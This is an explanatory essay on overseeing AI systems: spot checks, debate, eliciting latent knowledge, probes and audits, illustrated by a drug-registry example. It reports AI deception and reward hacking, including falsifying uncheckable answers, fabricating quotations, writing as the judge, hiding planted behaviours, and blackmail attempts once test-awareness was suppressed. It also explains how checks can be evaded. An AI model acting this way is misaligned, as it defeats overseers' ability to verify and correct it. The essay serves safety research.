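Suppose the registry system dismisses the panel and judges for itself whether the drug caused each illness. When the ministry asks about 60 cases picked at random, the system repeats what it said in its report. All 60 answers match, but they would match even if all 10,000 were false. Signatures wouldn't help, because the system would be signing its own answers. The mathematics would still be correct, but it would show only that the system's answers are consistent with its report.

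Partial control can be almost as bad. Suppose independent doctors can confirm 9,400 of the 10,000 answers, and the system knows which 600 they can't. If it needs to falsify 501 answers, it can choose them all from the 600, and checking the rest will never expose it. If the doctors can confirm 9,700, at least 201 of the false answers must be among those. Sixty checks would catch the system about 72% of the time, and about 145 would bring this back up to 95%. The share of answers that nobody outside can confirm therefore has to be smaller than the share that can be wrong without changing the result. This is one reason to keep some records outside the system.

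A panel of doctors can also stop working as an oracle even if the ministry still has access to it. In the models, an oracle is fixed, so its answer to a question doesn't depend on what came before. Doctors' judgments do depend on what came before, especially if they read the registry system's summary of a case before they judge it. The ministry could put 60 cases to an honest panel and mostly get the system's opinion back. If the system is dominant, the panel may have no practical way to make sense of the files without its summaries.

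Finally, the ministry has to be able to describe the computation it wants to check, such as counting the yeses and comparing the total with half. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that people can't describe, although overseers of advanced AI may well face them. For instance, the system might find a pattern across ten million records that nobody can state as a rule, and conclude from it that the drug is safe. The ministry could still ask the specialists about individual patients, but it wouldn't know which of their answers should change the conclusion.

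## Letting AI systems argue before a human judge

To find ten liver failures among half a million patients by spot checks, the ministry would have to read about 130,000 files. A second AI system that had studied the same records could name one of the ten patients, and the ministry would only have to read that patient's file.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a weaker judge picks a winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. According to the paper, only experiments can show where this holds.

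### Narrowing a dispute to one patient

A rival system can't refute every lie by naming one file. Suppose the registry system reports that 4,000 users of the drug have died, but the rival has the correct figure of 5,000. The ministry asks the registry system to divide its figure between the first and second halves of the patient list, and the registry system answers 2,100 and 1,900. These add up to 4,000, so at least one is too low, and the rival identifies one that is. The registry system then divides that figure in the same way. After at most 19 divisions, the dispute is about a single patient, whom the registry system counts as alive and the rival counts as dead. The ministry, which until then has only had to check additions, can try to telephone that patient.

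Irving and colleagues use this method to work out how many prime numbers are below a very large number. They also compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score at the end. Fully justifying the move would mean examining a huge tree of possible replies, and the beginner has seen one path through it.

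But the ministry must be able to check the last step. The same paper points out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. If the registry system is the only source on whether the patient is alive, the 19 divisions have achieved nothing, because the ministry still can't check the answer.

### The 2018 theorem

The mathematical version replaces the human judge with a program, H, that has limited time. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI system may offer a piece of evidence, x, then H can also confirm a "yes" to a question q whenever

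there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes

If a second system may reply with a statement y, the condition becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

In words, the first speaker has a statement that no reply can defeat. Each further round adds another such step and lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the same very large class that interactive proofs cover. The proof is two lines long, because computer scientists already knew how to write any PSPACE question as a chain of moves and replies. Debate doesn't require turning a judgement into an equation, so it also works when the judge consults an oracle.

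The theorem assumes perfect play on both sides, which could take unlimited computing power. Real systems have limits, so the more capable side may win even if it is wrong, just as a grandmaster can beat a beginner who has a winning chess position. For debate to work, the honest system must therefore be about as capable as its opponent.

Debate also requires an honest system. If both systems have learned to ignore the unusual code that one large hospital uses for liver failure, neither will bring it up, and the ministry will hear them agree that the drug is safe. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to answer everything in PSPACE.

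They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, like the one in the rewinding experiment. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two programs that could see the whole picture argued for different digits, one right and one wrong, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge chose the right digit for 88.9% of the pictures. This fell to 74.4% if the program arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to commit to one at the start. The programs could reveal misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about a pixel's colour.

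### Errors that nobody can find

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed part of the computing problem with a version of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. This requires the debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when its own reasoning is short. This is a reason to keep dividing claims into smaller ones and examining only a few.

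However, a dishonest debater can exploit the division of claims. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of the 2018 procedure with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest system claims that such a number is prime and splits the claim in two, saying that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. It can do this without knowing where the factor is. Its opponent knows that one of the two statements is false, but to know which, it would have to find a factor, and nobody has a practical way to do that for a well-chosen number. The opponent can guess,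 but with about 1,000 splits to go, it will almost certainly guess wrong at some point. From then on, the dishonest system is defending a true statement.

Here the opponent could avoid losing by running the quick test in front of the judge, but nobody has such a test for the safety of a drug. If the registry system divides its safety claim into estimates for 10,000 groups of patients, a rival might see from the overall death rate that something is wrong but be unable to say which group to look at.

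### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that smaller claim in the same way. The prover has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities, and if neither side can find one, the estimator wins.

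In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator knows that there is a factor somewhere. It could assign a 50% chance that the lower half contains no factor, and the same for the upper half. To object, the prover would have to say which of these estimates is too low. It doesn't know, so on average it gains nothing by objecting. The paper proves that an honest estimator can make estimates that withstand objections in this way, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

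However, some correct arguments lose. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose the drug is safe only if 100 separate claims are all true. If the estimator gives each claim 99% and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, and the prover may have great trouble showing that 99% should have been 100%. If the drug is safe as long as any 60 of the claims are true, the difference between 99% and 100% hardly matters. Spot checks have the same weakness, because they can't protect a result that one wrong answer would overturn.

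A correct argument for a safe drug would therefore fail if it were unstable. False arguments fail whether or not they are stable. For a safety check, rejecting a safe drug is a better mistake than approving an unsafe one, although patients also suffer when a ministry turns down good drugs.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, and that three of them found and fixed the error.

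### Judges who could not read the story

The first experiments with language models needed debaters who had an advantage over the judge. Researchers usually let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, which put the judge in much the same position as the ministry. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

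Early results were discouraging. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023, using texts hidden from the judges. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the debaters in that study were skilled humans, and that GPT-4 did worse as a debater.

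Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used better AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judges saw the question, the two possible answers and the arguments. They chose the right answer this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
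|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who had the full text had earlier answered about 89% of a similar set of questions correctly, so debate brought people close to the accuracy they might have had by reading the story. AI judges became more accurate when the researchers selected more persuasive arguments for the debaters, but less accurate when they did so for consultants.

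In a later study, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) made debating strategies compete over 20 generations, again with hidden texts. Strategies that won more debates generally led the judge to the right answer more often. But in one run, strategies based on deception overtook the rational ones in the last two generations.

The judges in Khan's study also had an independent check on the debaters' quotations from the story. A simple program compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified if it matched, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. The debaters still chose which passages to quote, but they couldn't pass off an invented quotation as genuine.

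The ministry would need something similar, such as a program outside the registry system's control that compares any record a debater quotes with the copy at the patient's hospital.

### When the judge can see everything

If debate helps mainly by revealing hidden passages, it should help less when nothing is hidden. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found this in 2024 when they tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic, where debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and often none over letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence and had little to do with better checking.

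Their own experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. One AI model defended its answer, either alone or against a critic that was free to agree with it. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

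In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without testing them. One critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if the pattern holds, before the ministry pays for a debate it should find out whether the critic knows more than the ministry's staff and whether the staff can test what the critic tells them.

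### Training with a judge that can be fooled

Debate began as a proposal for training AI systems, but most of the experiments above involved no training. The danger in training is reward hacking, in which a system learns to get high marks from a judge without giving better answers.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Except in one comparison run, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model reached 72.6% on new problems and then got worse, while the judge's marks kept rising. Among other ways of raising its marks, it had learned to write passages as if it were the judge. With a critic that trained alongside it, the model reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate with the critic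 closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

That is a modest gain, and the steadiness probably matters more, because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training before the model starts to get worse.

Without a word limit, however, the critic became long-winded and won almost every debate. The researchers think debate training leads players to fool the judge by default unless somebody limits them, but the limit of 50 to 150 words also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was criticising and easily swayed the judge. Adding a round in which the other side could answer the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

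In a separate test, the critic was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could learn to recognise correct solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of them. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a judge who follows any valid step. A real judge may be stubborn or confused, in which case an honest system can lose even when it has the correct answer.

Kenton and colleagues summarise 2026 results from two other teams. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. Their model's answers improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues found that a critic helped, but selecting its most persuasive arguments added little.

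### People with beliefs of their own

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. An honest debater would then have to overcome the judge's own opinion as well as the opponent. Two later experiments tested this.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

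In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions. Sceptical judges improved under both procedures, and for them the advantage of debate over consultancy could have been due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 507 people who judged statements about unfamiliar technology, such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

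Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and the debate group finished only a little above that. It also finished only nine points above the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be chance with about a hundred people in each condition. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence that debate helped.

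Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other before deciding did not help. Judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time.

AI judges were much less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the AI judges already knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from the debates. The result is still a reason for caution about replacing human judges with cheaper AI ones, as most debate training does.

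The debaters in these two studies were not trained to exploit the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side. The debates were chosen because the change had already swayed at least one AI judge. The shift is about half the size of the improvement Carro and colleagues measured, and it favours whichever side uses the technique, honest or not.

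### A judge with no data of her own

All of these judges were better placed than the ministry might be, because they had true pixels, verified quotations, the full problem, or at least some general knowledge of the subject. People with verified quotations reached 88% accuracy, while people with only the arguments reached 57.6%. The quotations probably explain some of this difference, but not all of it, because the questions and debaters also differed.

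Suppose the registry system and its rival have narrowed their dispute to one patient, and the ministry can learn about her only from these two systems. The registry system says she is alive, and the rival says she is dead. The ministry would hear the same two claims whichever system was lying, so it can decide only by its prior opinion or by which system argues better.

Debate can still greatly reduce how much outside evidence the ministry has to collect. To expose the false count of 4,000 deaths, the ministry has to confirm only one death that the registry system denies. But it can't know in advance which one, so outside evidence has to exist for many more. If hospitals, families and undertakers could confirm 4,500 of the 5,000 deaths, the registry system couldn't fit them all into a total of 4,000. However the system divided its figures, the rival could always choose a half with more confirmable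 deaths than the system admitted, until it reached a single denied death that an outsider could confirm. If outsiders could confirm only 3,900, the registry system could admit all of those and hide 1,000 of the others, and the rival couldn't prove the count false although it could detect the error.

The rival also needs a way to learn about the deaths. If it gets its copy of the records from the registry system, the 1,000 deaths may already be missing, and the two systems will agree on 4,000.

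## Reading what a model knows from its internals

In a debate, the ministry learns only what the two AI systems include in their arguments. Suppose the registry system has worked out that the blood-pressure drug damages livers but leaves this out of its arguments. The conclusion should still be somewhere in the system's internal calculations. If the ministry could find it there, it could learn about the damage without an honest opponent or 130,000 patient files.

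Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't necessarily report. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to elicit it is some variation on asking the model what it thinks. That fails if the model has learned to say what people expect to hear.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The building has far more locks and other devices than its owner could operate, so an AI system runs it. The system predicts what the security camera would show under each possible plan, then carries out one whose predicted video would look good to people.

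The video looks good whether the AI's plan stops a burglar, swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues think it is unnecessarily dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect against one's own AI.

They would rather ask the system, since it could hardly predict the video from a hacked camera without representing the hack in some form. They imagine adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the system's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as very obvious tampering. Two quite different reporters would do well in training:

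- The direct translator finds what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and says whether that is in the vault or in a burglar's bag.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases, the person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Nobody can tell from the training data which reporter they have trained.

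The ministry would have the same trouble if it trained a reporter on 2,000 patients whose illnesses doctors had thoroughly investigated. Both kinds of reporter could get all 2,000 right, then disagree about the first patient whose file misleads her doctors. The problem would be worse if the doctors had misjudged 20 of the 2,000 and nobody had noticed. The simulator would match all 2,000 of their verdicts and the translator only 1,980, so training would wrongly favour the simulator.

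If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the camera shows the same picture in both, only the human simulator has to give the same answer twice. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describes a strategy that uses this difference by rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening. The hard part is making sure the reporter's answer depends on the diamond and not on some other hidden difference between the two worlds.

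Alex Flint made a similar point with planets in his 2020 reply to Christiano's essay on inaccessible information. Suppose a society that has never heard of Newton trains a model to predict where the planets will appear in the sky. The model may have found something equivalent to the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off its weights. People could also train it to explain its predictions, but because they don't know the law, they would have to reward explanations for being short and plausible. They might then get a model that is good at giving plausible explanations.

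Gravity is a fairly easy example, because anyone given a short law can test it. In his essay, Christiano worries more about knowledge that resembles intuition, whose only support may be a good record of predictions. The registry system's knowledge of livers could easily be of this kind.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers and guesses one fact from them. It often does no more than add them up with different weights:

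score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the model's activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant that also belongs to the probe. A positive score means yes. Real models have thousands of activations at each point in a text, but this example uses two. Suppose patients harmed by the drug typically produce the activations (3, 1) and other patients produce (1, 2). With weights of 1 and −1 and b = −0.5, the first group scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the second scores 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the probe separates them.

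To build a probe, the ministry would record the registry system's activations for the 2,000 investigated patients, choose the weights using 1,500 of them, and test the probe on the other 500. A good score on those 500 would show that the probe hasn't just memorised the answers. Because a probe this simple can't work out much by itself, the score would also suggest that the information was already in the activations.

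But doctors could explain the illnesses of all 500 test patients. In that group, "the drug caused this" and "a doctor would conclude that the drug caused this" are true of the same patients, so a probe that detects the doctor's conclusion gets the same test score as one that detects the cause. The probe might even track something cruder, such as the usual code for liver failure, and then miss every case at the large hospital that uses a different code. The 99% score is therefore an estimate for patients whose illness doctors can explain, and the ministry has to assume that it also holds for the rest.

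Researchers can make that assumption safer by testing the probe on patients whose doctors were wrong at first and learned the true cause from an autopsy. A probe that identified the true cause in those patients would not just be repeating the first diagnosis. This test covers only mistakes that someone eventually discovers.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions two more weaknesses of probes. A probe detects only what someone thought to train it to detect, and it may recover information that the model encodes but never uses.

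### Secrets planted on purpose

To test a method for reading a model's internals, researchers need facts they can check, so they plant a secret in the model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know the secret can use the method to recover it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to keep secrets. One gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another obeyed a coded instruction that it would not reveal, and the third gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor.

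The two best methods worked without looking inside the model. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer themselves ("My secret is:") and let it finish the sentence. In the other, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, where its training in secrecy might not apply. These methods let the auditor learn the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They worked much less well on the secret word, but improved when the researchers asked for it in another language.

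Tools that read the model's internals also helped in most of the tests, but less. A model asked for its secret can refuse without using the secret in its calculations, so the tools may find nothing to read at that moment. An earlier draft of the study overstated how well these tools worked, because two kinds of model had been trained on little besides their secrets, which biased their activations toward the secret. For the final version, the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

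In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a larger test, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right.

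| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's answers in many ways | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model many plain texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" of the model's activations | 22.3% |

Honesty steering takes a pattern that the researchers found by comparing honest and dishonest answers and adds it to the model's activations. This made the audits worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those.

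How much the internals helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the easiest models, which had learned it from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, the auditor's success rate averaged 46.9% with the five internals-based tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the tougher training, those tools lowered the rate by nearly four points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training, the success rate averaged 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

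Access to a model's internals sometimes helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into patterns people can label. Starting the model's answers for it in many different ways and letting it continue worked in 15 runs, without any access to internals. Another model cheated on programming tests. The sparse autoencoder found patterns related to competitive programming, but the auditor still didn't guess the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one.

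In one audit, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. In another, human teams that could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests. This is some reason to keep working on ways to read models' internals.

These rates make a clean audit rather weak evidence. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding something. It runs an audit that finds 58% of hidden behaviours and never raises a false alarm, and the audit finds nothing. The chance is now

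(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

At the 22% rate for the hardest models, it would be about 8%. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would flag a harmless one.

Planted secrets may also be easier to find than real ones. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while what a model learns over its whole training could be spread much more widely. Researchers know what they planted, so they can recognise it when they find it. But if the registry system has discovered a new way that drugs injure the liver, there may be no word for it yet.

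### Words that a model is ready to say

The July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues tried to read concepts that a model is using but hasn't mentioned, without training a probe for each one. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words for any point in the model's processing. It starts from an average:

J = average of (change in final activations / small change in activations at this layer)

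The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts, and the final activations include those for later words. To score every word in the model's vocabulary, the method multiplies the model's current activations by J, then by the model's own table for turning final activations into words. A high score means the current activations generally make the model more likely to say that word, now or later.

For example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout although the model never said it. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows the model was using the concept to reach its answer.

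Researchers also used the lens on a model that others had trained to cater to the biases of the programs that graded its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for this model even when the question was unrelated, but never for a comparison model. However, the people counting those two words already knew the aim. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

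Another result is more worrying for anyone who relies on behavioural tests. In a scenario meant to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the readout included "fake" and "fictional". The researchers suppressed these and related words inside the model. The share of runs in which it said it was being tested then fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

However, the lens leaves most of the model's internal activity unread. The patterns it can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, though they affect what the model can report far more than that share suggests. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped part of that concept for the same part of another. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the readable part, and in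 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

The model can also use information that never appears in the readout. Given a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it continued the text and broke its own lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Similarly, the registry system might sort patients by risk without "liver" appearing in the lens until somebody asks it about livers. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the lens, and they can't predict which tasks will do so.

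The readout is also only a list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected. Some lists make no sense to anyone. If the ministry saw "drug", "liver" and "safe", it wouldn't know whether the system had concluded that the drug was safe for the liver or had considered and rejected that idea.

### True readings of false data

Even a perfect probe would show the ministry only what the registry system represents. If the system ignores the large hospital's unusual code, it would wrongly represent the drug as safe, and the probe would accurately detect that representation.

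Missing records are a harder case. If somebody deletes the ten liver failures before the data reach the system, it receives the same records as if those patients had never fallen ill. Its activations would also be the same, apart from any deliberate randomness, so no probe or lens could reveal the deletion. The vault is an easier case because the system has both the picture and the plan for tampering with the camera.

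Reading internals also requires access to the model. A user who sees only the registry system's answers has no activations to probe. If the company runs the probe, the ministry needs at least proof that the readings came from the system in use.

Anthropic published the July study, and most of the results are about its own model, Claude. The company invited several outside experts to comment on the study (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Outsiders can also try the lens on models whose weights are public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. But to repeat the measurements on Claude, they would need Anthropic to give them access to its internals.

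## How the public relies on experts, institutions and AI

Almost nobody who takes the blood-pressure drug will train a probe, judge a debate or call a hospital about its records. Patients, doctors and officials each believe what they do about the drug mainly because someone else believes it. A patient asks her doctor, who has read the health ministry's advice, and the ministry relies on its statisticians and on the company that runs the registry.

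People can hardly avoid relying on experts, institutions and AI, because they don't have time to check every claim themselves. If a person comes across 30 factual claims a day that might affect her, and a decent check of each takes two hours, checking them all would take 60 hours a day.

### Believing without the evidence

According to Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), a patient can rationally believe that a drug is safe without having any evidence about it, if she has good reasons to think her doctor has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons are about the doctor, such as how long he trained, and add nothing to the case for the drug itself. Some philosophers would still call them evidence about the drug. Hardwig thinks the label matters little, because the patient's reasons are only as good as the doctor's.

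Scientists also rely on other experts. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. The physicists spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper.

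Hardwig argues that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection, but if the experts reject it, she should usually accept that it is a bad one, even if it still seems good to her. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues.

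Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain for the blood-pressure drug ends with the registry system. If the doctor, the ministry and the company have all accepted the system's report without checking it, their agreement adds no evidence that it is correct.

Leaving the checking to others is reasonable only if some of them do it. Suppose 10,000 doctors prescribe the drug, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking into its safety properly. About ten will, and if they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is below one in 20,000. The other doctors can rely on those ten, as long as the ten can get the evidence and their colleagues hear what they find. If the registry refuses all ten access to the evidence, thousands of doctors will be relying on checks that never took place.

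### Five ways to choose between experts

Hardwig thinks that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is a little more hopeful. He asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself, and considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including credentials
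- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, because she doesn't know whether their technical premises are true. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. This kind of evidence is especially weak for AI, because a language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whichever position it is defending.

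Agreement from other experts is worth more, but only if they aren't copying one another. Suppose an expert would call the drug safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it is harmful. Her verdict of "safe" then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a second expert agrees, the combined ratio is

3 × P(second agrees | first says safe, drug is safe) / P(second agrees | first says safe, drug is harmful)

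If the second expert is equally accurate and works independently, his fraction is also 3, and multiplying the two gives 9. Starting from even odds, the chance that the drug is safe is 75% after one verdict and 90% after both. But if he always repeats what the first expert says, his fraction is 1 and the result stays at 3. Goldman shows that someone who repeats the first expert's view 80% of the time, whether or not it is true, also adds nothing, and neither would a thousand people like him.

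A second opinion adds support if it rests on separate evidence, or if the second expert examined the first one's reasons and could have caught a mistake. Ten copies of one AI model given the same records are closer to one opinion repeated than to ten experts' opinions, and different models may also share errors. A doctor who asks the registry system before giving her own opinion may also be repeating another's judgment, and her patients would have no way of knowing.

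Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. A medical exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, which works tolerably well for people because they normally spend years with patients before they qualify. An AI system could get full marks and still misread a hospital's codes. Lee (2026) points out in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't fit. She thinks AI tools for evaluating research are particularly prone to this.

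Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can learn that the registry's operator earns a fee on every prescription, but would find it harder to learn what training has led the AI system to favour.

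Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 couldn't say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something others don't. Luck is an even less likely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine out of thousands that cures a patient.

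An AI system can earn a track record in the same way, but only on claims that are later settled by data it doesn't control. Suppose the registry system forecasts 400 liver failures next year, and a year later it counts 400. The forecast appears correct, but the system produced both numbers. Comparing the forecast with the hospitals' own lists would test it independently. Other claims are never settled, such as whether a patient who died would have lived without the drug.

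A good record on one kind of claim is also weak evidence about other kinds. A system trying to mislead people could be honest in every forecast they can check and lie only about claims they can't. Even if the system is honest, a record of 60 correct forecasts should do little to reassure someone worried about a side effect that harms one user in 50,000.

### Who can answer for an opaque model?

Goldman's novice chooses which person to trust. When a scientist relies on an AI model, it is less clear whom she is trusting, and philosophers disagree about whether she must be trusting a person at all.

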